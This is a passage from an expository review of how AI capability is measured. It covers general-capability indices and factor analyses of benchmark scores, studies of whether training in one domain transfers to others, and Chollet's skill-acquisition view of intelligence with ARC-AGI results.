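The formula can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link them. Suppose an old model and a newer one were both scored on an easy benchmark, and the newer one and a third model were both scored on a hard benchmark. The formula can then place the old model and the third model on the same scale. Ho and colleagues call this "stitching". They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

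The formula fit well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability scores also tracked a separate measure, how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues nevertheless wrote that a single number does not cleanly capture what models can do. They assumed one ability for simplicity, so the index is not itself evidence that only one exists, although large errors in its predictions would have been evidence against the idea.

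By June 2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks into one index. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A chart by Globaia shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own domain. The index therefore combines breadth and level in one score, whereas the grid by Morris and colleagues separates them.

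### What one number leaves out

The index's errors differ systematically between model families. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, well below the 75% found in other studies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because this analysis covered more varied benchmarks and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar cases. A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weight to tests of *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a long task on a computer, and negative weight to some tests of vision and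 very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on agentic coding, so the component may simply reflect that company's priorities.

Krakauer asked whether the general factor, which he calls G, changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half the scores were missing. All 28 pairs among the eight benchmarks with enough data correlated positively. (One passage attributes the 28 pairs to six benchmarks, which have only 15.) His main analyses use the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks or smaller groups of models from one period:

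| Models | Five benchmarks: share explained by G | Four benchmarks: share explained by G |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7 models) | 92% (8 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7 models) | 80% (7 models) |
| September 2024 onwards | too few models | 64% (4 models) |

Krakauer's explanation is that in the first period every company used the same method, training larger networks on more data, so models differed mainly in how far that method had been taken. Companies then began to specialise. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on code or tool use, and skills that had improved together no longer did.

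This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Seven models are very few for estimating a correlation, and the last figure comes from four models on four tests, too few for parallel analysis. No second factor passed parallel analysis in any group large enough to try it. Saturation could also explain part of the fall. When most models score near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers its correlation with other benchmarks.

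Krakauer also subtracted G from the scores and found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. He took this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction alone produces nearly all of that average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in G, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that have equal variance and always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were those for school arithmetic and short programming tasks.

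A single scale fits scores least well when people take the same tests as AI models. An August 2026 extension of Epoch's index rates every test-taker on four abilities instead of one, and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The abilities cover abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one ability. The best models were probably ahead of every human group in science. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts, though newer models may have caught up.

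The details are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores existed and the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. It is much clearer that more than one axis is needed, because no single ranking can fit both most people, who find the puzzles easy and do badly on graduate science questions, and the many models that show the opposite pattern.

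### Other reasons why scores rise together

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, which can make scores on different benchmarks correlate even if each ability improved separately. Similarly, a car built in 2025 has better brakes and a better stereo than one built in 1975, so the two qualities correlate across cars of all ages, though engineers improved them separately. To see how much of the AI factor arises this way, researchers have estimated the effect of release date or model size and removed it from the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) did this with model size on 19 kinds of reasoning task.

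| Study | What the researcher removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | model size | mean correlation 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | release date | first component 90% of variance | 77% |
| Zhu | release date | first factor 74.5% of shared variance | 59.6% |

Zhu's drop is uncertain, with an interval from a small rise in the share to a fall of more than 30 percentage points. All three studies suggest that time or size inflates the factor, but that most of it remains after correction. The correction can remove too much, because if general ability is real and has grown, removing the trend also removes some of that ability.

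The remaining correlation between benchmark scores need not come from one ability. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies all the tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising it. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Even in the contingent world, a rich company's model would beat a poor company's model released the same day on every test, because the rich company could pay for more training in every field.

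Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a company that concentrated on agentic coding did not also produce models that were outstanding at mathematics. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy the data if models improved across domains without it. Neither point is decisive. A strong general ability combined with some specialised training would also produce a large first component and a small second one, and companies might buy specialised data to gain a modest advantage over competitors.

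The tests may be too alike to distinguish between abilities. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Kearns explains that tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with geography scores as with scores on another mathematics benchmark, nobody has shown that the benchmark measures mathematics in particular. Epoch AI's correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 narrowly meet the requirement for discriminant validity.

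If one factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, either different fields draw on the same ability, or the benchmarks all reward something narrower, such as reading a self-contained question carefully and giving an answer that a computer can mark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found weaknesses in validity in nearly every paper. Even tests of a single ability can produce a dominant factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. It still explained 76.8% after the researchers controlled for abstract reasoning, which they took as evidence that creativity is separate from abstract reasoning. But abstract reasoning is only one part of general capability, so the creativity factor and a general capability factor could still be largely the same.

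Finally, the result depends on which tests are included. The study behind the four-axis index dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, before fitting people and models on a single axis. This was reasonable because one axis could not accommodate them, but any collection that leaves out what people find trivial will make models look more uniformly able, compared with people, than they are.

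### The same dispute about people

Psychologists agree that g exists as a statistical pattern but disagree about whether it is also a cause. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers proposed brain speed or a particular brain network. Those who see g as a cause can point out that it predicts education, job performance and health, and that the g factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. But both findings could also hold if g only summarized test scores, just as a school's average mark predicts how its pupils will do without causing it.

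Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and every test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component explains 55% of the variance, well within the usual range for people. To reach AI's correlation of 0.73, each test would have to use 73% of the abilities. This is plausible if nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand written instructions, keep track of details and write a clear answer.

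In a more recent theory, *mutualism*, separate abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words and facts, which make reading easier. Mutualism also involves no single underlying ability, but a gain in one skill spreads to others. If AI worked like this, we would not be in the "deep" world, but progress in one field could still bring progress in many. Under Thomson's theory, by contrast, training would help only on tests that use the small abilities it improved.

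Scores collected at one time cannot easily distinguish these theories, in people or in AI. For AI, adding training in only one field is a better test.

### What a general factor predicts

The factor is useful for predicting results on a new benchmark that resembles the existing ones. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with others. These predictions were easier than they would be for a wholly new field, because the eleven benchmarks always included the other three work benchmarks.

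Predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of task. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning that involves completing a grid of patterns. When the grids were pictures, scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B scored highest, at 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 40% and GPT-5 at 28%, while people average 81%. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the models' overall scores across the study's three tests did correlate strongly (0.86) with their general ability. Still, the result shows that a model with a high average can do badly on a particular kind of task, though this one may depend as much on seeing the picture properly as on reasoning.

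A better test would use many tasks unlike anything in the models' training. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that it is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training included. The factor also does not measure abilities that every model lacks, because it describes differences between models and a task on which they all score zero does not affect it.

Scores are also harder to interpret above human level. The ECI has no maximum, and Epoch AI intends ten points to mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale. But a benchmark stops measuring progress once models answer everything correctly, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. Further gains on the index depend on harder tests, which are easiest to write and mark in fields with clear answers. A model could therefore lead the index by a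 wide margin, and surpass every expert in science, while remaining worse than a competent person at work that no benchmark covers.

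## Whether training in one domain improves performance in others

Since 2025, many groups have tested transfer by training a model in one field and measuring how its scores change in others. Most of them used small open models. The extra training often helps in fields already covered in pretraining, but it helps much less with unfamiliar kinds of task.

### General ability without transfer

Psychologists have also tested this in people by giving them long practice at one mental skill. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of working-memory training, video games, music and chess. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, which psychologists call near transfer. The researchers estimated far transfer, to skills such as reasoning or language, at zero after accounting for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

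Human intelligence nevertheless has a general factor, which describes how people differ from one another, while transfer is a change that training causes within one person. Someone who does well on memory tests probably reasons well too, but practising those tests won't necessarily improve their reasoning.

Transfer can also exist without a general factor. Suppose several developers each divide ten units of training between mathematics and code, and each unit adds one point to their model's score in its own field and half a point in the other. A developer who puts eight units into mathematics gets a model that scores 9 in mathematics and 6 in code, and one who puts eight into code gets the reverse. Every unit raises both scores, but the two scores have a correlation of −1 across the models.

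The result from human memory exercises is a weak guide to AI, because a language model uses largely the same weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) for every task. Training in one field changes those weights, so it has more ways to help or harm performance in other fields than memory exercises do in people.

### How practice in one field can help in another

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) attributes positive transfer to sub-skills or representations that two tasks share. Pretraining is a likely source of these. For example, the internal features that help a model follow "unless the tenant gives notice" in a lease may also help it follow a condition in a program, so training on programs could improve those features for both tasks.

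A model can also pick up working habits that are useful in any subject, such as checking an answer or going back to try another approach. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes models that practised mathematics problems over several turns with feedback from a teacher. On programming problems, their first answers were about as good as before the training, but they made better use of feedback afterwards.

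The third possibility is that training draws out an ability the model already has. A pretrained model may solve a problem on some attempts but not others, or solve it but give the answer in a form the marking program cannot read. Almost any training with rewards might correct either problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which Alibaba's open Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Other model families benefited much less.

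Reinforcement learning cannot draw out what a model never does. In a common version, the model makes a group of G attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the group teaches nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability q and the reward is all or nothing, this happens with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

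If each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of success, all eight will fail 43% of the time. *ArgGYM* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from training the small model Qwen3.5-4B to reason about arguments. On one type of task, only 1 of 2,480 sampled answers earned a reward. At that rate, all eight answers in a group would fail 99.7% of the time. The model still could not do the task after training.

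### Learning from rewards and learning by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of training a model on the same mathematics problems. They started with two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with about 14 billion weights. They rewarded one copy when its own solutions reached the correct final answer, and trained the other to reproduce correct solutions from a larger model, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*.

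| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After supervised training | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The second group of tests covers science, programming, planning and medicine, and the third includes conversation and following instructions. The published average of 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning appears to be an error, since the four underlying scores average 51.0%. Both methods improved reasoning outside mathematics, but supervised training more than halved the average on everyday language tasks. A second supervised copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, fell to 29.0% on those tasks.

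The gains from reinforcement learning are less broad than the averages suggest. On the planning test the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and without that test the average for other reasoning rises by 9.5 points instead of 21. Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics)

For non-reasoning tasks, the figure is +29 after reinforcement learning and −41 after supervised training. But nearly nine-tenths of the +29 comes from one conversation test, where the score rose from 10% to 28%. That is a large relative gain partly because the starting score was so low.

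Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the model practises on text it wrote itself, so training mostly changes how likely it is to write things it already tended to write. Supervised training pulls it towards another model's style, even where that style doesn't help. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-trained copy had changed its ranking of only 14 of the tokens it used, compared with 158 for the supervised copy. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are suited to working through a hard problem.

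*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of reinforcement learning and supervised training on five component skills: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Reinforcement learning kept the five in balance, while supervised training made one or two stand out and left others, such as simulation, weaker than before training. Training on mathematics transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks with either method. The study shares an author and a training recipe with Huan and colleagues' study, so it is more a closer look at the same effect than an independent confirmation.

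Two 2026 papers provide independent evidence, though. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 43.4% to 10.1%, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics left that score unchanged. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* finds a similar difference between imitation and reinforcement learning within mathematics, using a model from another family, Google's Gemma-3-4B. Learning to imitate counterexamples to theorems left the model's score on school arithmetic problems at about 82%, while adding reinforcement learning raised it to 88%.

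### Which fields gain from other fields' data

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, where the solver works out who is lying. The separate puzzle set had 36 other types of puzzle. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

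| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's performance in mathematics improved almost as much from training on logic problems as from training on mathematics problems. Its performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly from training on problems of the same type. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, which any further training could activate, but had seen few puzzles of these kinds.

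But much of the gain in the first two columns may have little to do with reasoning. The science test offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. In this experiment the untrained model scored about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6% and training on logic raised it to 21.5%, both still below chance. Yin and colleagues tested the same untrained model with a different set-up and measured 43.4% on the science test and 71.6% on the mathematics test. Yang and colleagues' starting score on the mathematics test was around 40%.

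The improvement in mathematics is probably real but smaller. Yin and colleagues started from a higher baseline and still saw a gain of about eight points after training on mathematics, and nearly the same gain after training on ordinary chat requests. By their classification, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted answers were already rare before training.

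Using larger models, Cheng and colleagues found the same division among domains. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training on data from the other domains. Performance in logic, predicting a program's output, and reading tables improved much less unless the model trained on those tasks directly. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores more on easier tests than on harder ones.

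Their clearest case is the zebra puzzle, which asks the solver to work out a full arrangement of people, houses and attributes from a list of clues. Three models of the smaller size that other groups had trained on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. A model trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 39%. So a model could become much better at competition mathematics and still solve almost no puzzles that require a kind of deduction that looks closely related.

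None of these experiments measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, so the familiarity explanation remains a guess, though it fits a further test by Cheng and colleagues. On competition mathematics, the untrained 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one when both had 64 attempts per problem, as expected if training had only made existing solutions more reliable. On zebra puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the untrained one did not.

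### Mathematics, code and games

Practice on mathematics seems to substitute for practice on code better than the reverse, at least in small models. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to pick the best of several candidate solutions. On programming problems, it chose correctly 34.7% of the time before training, 36.5% after practice on mathematics and 36.8% after practice on code, so mathematics gave most of the benefit of code practice, though both gains were small. On three mathematics contests, practice on mathematics added 13.9 points on average and practice on code added 4.7.

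The asymmetry may come from how answers are graded rather than from the difference between mathematics and coding. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that rewards for code are less accurate than rewards for mathematics, because a faulty program can pass a short list of tests and a sound one can fail for a trivial reason. Better tests might reduce the asymmetry.

The effect nearly disappears in a larger and more capable model. *ROSS* (2026) reports separate reinforcement learning runs in mathematics and code on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion at a time.

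| Training | Mathematics average | Code average |
|---|---|---|
| Before these runs | 72.8% | 39.7% |
| Mathematics | 75.2% | 41.2% |
| Code | 74.2% | 42.1% |

Training in either field improved performance in the other by roughly 60% as much as in the trained field. But the gains are only one or two points, so much of this pattern could be due to chance.

The ROSS team then saved the model's successful attempts from the mathematics run, had another model mark the useful passages, and trained the final version to reproduce them. This raised its code average from 41.2% to 44.2%, about the same as the code-trained model reached after the same process with its own code. That process raised the code-trained model's mathematics score less, from 74.2% to 75.0%. Here supervised training in one domain improved performance in the other, probably because the model was imitating its own work.

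Training on games can also improve reasoning. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games drawn with text characters and compared it with copies trained on 100 mathematics problems or 100 code problems. On 3,100 separate reasoning problems, the original model scored 56.0%, the code-trained one 59.0%, the mathematics-trained one 62.3% and the game-trained one 63.5%. The difference between the game-trained and mathematics-trained models is small but statistically significant.

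The comparison gives games some advantage, because a game can generate endless new situations while the 100 mathematics problems stay the same, and because some of the test problems were themselves games. The changes in performance were inconclusive on a set of mathematics competitions and a test of real software repairs.

### Conflicting updates and forgetting

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve performance on a task. If g_A is the gradient for task A and g_B the gradient for task B, a small step of size η along g_B changes performance on A by approximately

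η × |g_A| × |g_B| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Training on B helps A if the angle is less than 90 degrees and harms it if the angle is greater. Mixing the two tasks doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose that B's gradient is three times as long as A's and cos θ is −0.4. In units where A's gradient has length 1, a combined step changes A by 1 + 3 × (−0.4) = −0.2, so the model gets worse at A while practising it.

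*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the gradients for mathematics and chat conflicted and differed in length in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Models trained on a mixture did worse than the best specialist in each field. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3-4B learned less from a mixture of four domains than from each domain alone. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, saw hardly any interference, and their mixed training matched or beat training on single domains. All six of their domains were reasoning problems with checkable answers, so they may have placed similar demands on the model.

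When a developer trains a model on domains one after another, the order matters. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 78% and 25%. A science score of 25% is what guessing would give, so the later mathematics training may have changed how the model answered multiple-choice questions as well as what it knew. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 64% on logic, compared with 88% after training on logic alone and 95% after training on all three mixed together.

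Specialising a model further in one field can worsen its performance in others. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another on mostly hard ones. The second copy scored six points higher on each of two competitions, but it scored 73.1% on short programming exercises, compared with 82.3% for the first. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model at intervals during mathematics training and found that its mathematics scores kept rising while its scores in other fields fell slightly below their starting level. The gap widened until the model had been through all the data once.

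Training on one kind of task can lower performance even on closely related ones. The tasks in *ArgGYM* involve arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn, and training more than doubled the model's success at them. But on an outside test of the same general kind of reasoning, its score fell by 2 points overall and by almost 7 on one type of question about exceptions.

### Conversation, writing and long projects

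ASI would have to be good at work that programs can't mark, so the most important kind of transfer is from problems they can mark to work they can't. Yin and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base either on mathematics with automatic marking or on chat requests with a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The conversation score is the share of answers that a judging model preferred to those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

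| Training | Mathematics | Short programs | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematics training improved conversation, but only about half as much as chat training did. Chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as mathematics training did. Grading only the final answer does not reward tact, clarity or relevance, whereas a reward model may indirectly favour correct reasoning. However, the chat requests covered many subjects, so part of their advantage may come from variety.

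The result doesn't hold for every starting point. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes similar training of Qwen3-4B, which, unlike the Base version, had already been through its developer's later training stages. Mathematics training raised its mathematics average from 53.5 to 61.7, but its chat score fell from 37.9 to 37.0 and its instruction-following score from 28.7 to 27.6. Chat training lowered its mathematics average from 53.5 to 51.6. This is probably because a base model has a lot of unused ability that any training can draw out, and a finished model has much less.

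Evidence on writing is thinner. *R2-Write* (2026) compares open models with and without long reasoning, and finds that long reasoning improves writing much less than mathematics. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), training on word games made three small Qwen models better at understanding humour and metaphor, solving practical problems creatively and writing stories. Word games have checkable answers, so this is transfer from checkable to open-ended work, although word games are much closer to writing than algebra is. After training, the two smaller models also used a narrower range of words.

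There is little evidence on social judgement beyond one indirect test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares 11 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using a measure of "warm restraint". Reasoning made no clear difference on average and did not significantly lower any model's score. Because both modes use the same weights, the comparison measures the effect of longer reasoning rather than the effect of training.

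Results are more encouraging for long projects. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model then improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one that involves building complete software systems, with up to ten hours per task, it finished 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, although nothing in its training was that long.

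The model seems to have learned to finish its work. Before training, its median failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the required checks. It had typically missed a requirement, broken something that used to work, or tested only the cases its own program handled. The reward was the share of new requirements met, and it dropped to zero if any existing feature broke. The habit of finishing work should also help with legal briefs or laboratory protocols, but the experiment only tested transfer from coding tasks to other coding tasks. Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no programming, raised a software repair score from 20.5% to 26.3%. They work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and therefore has a commercial interest in their value.

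### From small models to the frontier

Gains of 20 points from unrelated data are unlikely in frontier models. Gains that large came from base models with a few billion weights, which had not yet learned to use the abilities they gained in pretraining. In the more capable 35-billion-weight model, mathematics training raised the score on code by 1.5 points. Frontier models have already been trained extensively in many fields, so they probably have even fewer unused abilities for unrelated training to bring out. Most of the experiments also used Qwen models, which respond unusually well to almost any reward.

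Cheng and colleagues found the difference between familiar and unfamiliar fields at both 7 billion and 32 billion weights, so it has better support at larger scale. But pretraining covers more subjects for a larger model, so fewer fields may be unfamiliar to it. A larger model may also be better at discovering new solutions during training. On competition mathematics, the untrained version of the larger model never caught up with the trained one, however many attempts it had. Scale could therefore weaken the transfer that comes from drawing out existing abilities and strengthen the transfer that comes from new abilities. None of these experiments is large enough to show which effect is larger.

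Laboratories' training methods offer some further evidence. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), developers of frontier models often train a separate expert for each domain and then combine them, because training one model on everything causes interference. Other laboratories train in stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia reports that an initial stage of training on human preferences made its model considerably better at reasoning, and that later stages in particular domains rarely harmed the gains from earlier ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a conflict between following instructions strictly and pleasing human judges, and recommends ordering the stages to limit the damage.

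Like developers' spending on specialised data, this extra work suggests that training in mathematics and code doesn't reliably improve everything else. But developers do train some subjects together. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, learned from just two expert models, one trained for reasoning across several fields and one for acting as an agent. It wrote its own answers, and the relevant expert assessed them token by token. Its developers evidently judged that the various kinds of reasoning were similar enough to learn together, but that carrying out a long task on a computer was different enough from solving a problem to need a separate expert.

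## Learning unfamiliar tasks and forming new concepts

Even if training in one field does little for unfamiliar ones, a system could still become good at everything by learning each new field quickly as needed. Some researchers think this ability is what makes a mind general, and that its skills, however many, are only the result. An ASI would also have to go beyond what people already know, which may take concepts nobody has thought of yet.

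### Intelligence as efficient learning

Infants know almost nothing about the world, but they soon work out that hidden objects still exist and that dropped ones fall. *Situation Perception* (Yuan and Chua, 2026) argues that intelligence therefore can't consist of stored knowledge. François Chollet made a similar argument about skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough training data or hand-written rules, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high score may reflect the developer's effort more than the system's intelligence.

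Chollet instead proposed *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains for the knowledge and experience it uses. Without some weighting terms, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × GD ÷ (P + E)]

- P stands for *priors*, the share of the task's solution that the system already contains before it starts.
- E stands for *experience*, the share that it takes in from data about the task.
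- GD is *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that someone could not get from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. If GD is 0, fitting the examples solves the task.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6. The first started with 0.1 of the solution and got another 0.4 from practice, so it scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The second started with 0.7 and got the other 0.3 from practice, so it scores 0.6/1 = 0.6. The first scores higher because it had to work out half of the solution itself, while the second got all of it from its developer and its data.

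Chollet measures these shares by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can compute them exactly. He limits the average to tasks that matter to people.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids and a test grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the test grid. In one public example, the input has green lines on a black background, and the output is the same except that every black area completely enclosed by green is yellow. A person sees the rule in seconds and leaves an area black if the green line around it has a gap.

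The design holds two of Chollet's quantities roughly constant. Everyone gets the same few examples, and the puzzles need only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as what an object is or what it means for one thing to be inside another. Each puzzle has a different rule, which keeps the generalisation difficulty high. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for the original.

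The skill a solver can learn from each of these puzzles is very small. *PotARCin* (2026) distinguishes working out one puzzle's rule from continual learning, in which a system keeps adding skills over a long period. A solver might also produce the right grid without having a rule that works on closely related puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click cells, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In one game, called tu93, the player has to find a way through a maze and discover how its guards and moving patrols behave. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

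The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. If an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and then gets stuck, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 25%. The score penalizes extra actions but not the computation an AI uses between them.

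When the Foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Games that did not meet this standard were dropped. The baseline for a level is the median among those who completed it. An AI that finishes every game has therefore done more than a typical person would.

### How the scores rose

On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, at 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

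Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose later and much faster. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% when the Foundation analysed 160 of their games. The table gives scores on private games, which developers cannot see.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | none |
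| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results released on 4 December. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, but that score is close to other models' adapted scores and far above Fable's standard score.

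### What the two setups measure

In the standard setup, the model makes each move in a separate request and keeps only the notes it chose to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI pressed for this change after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, Sol finished all six levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used one method for every company to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score since September.

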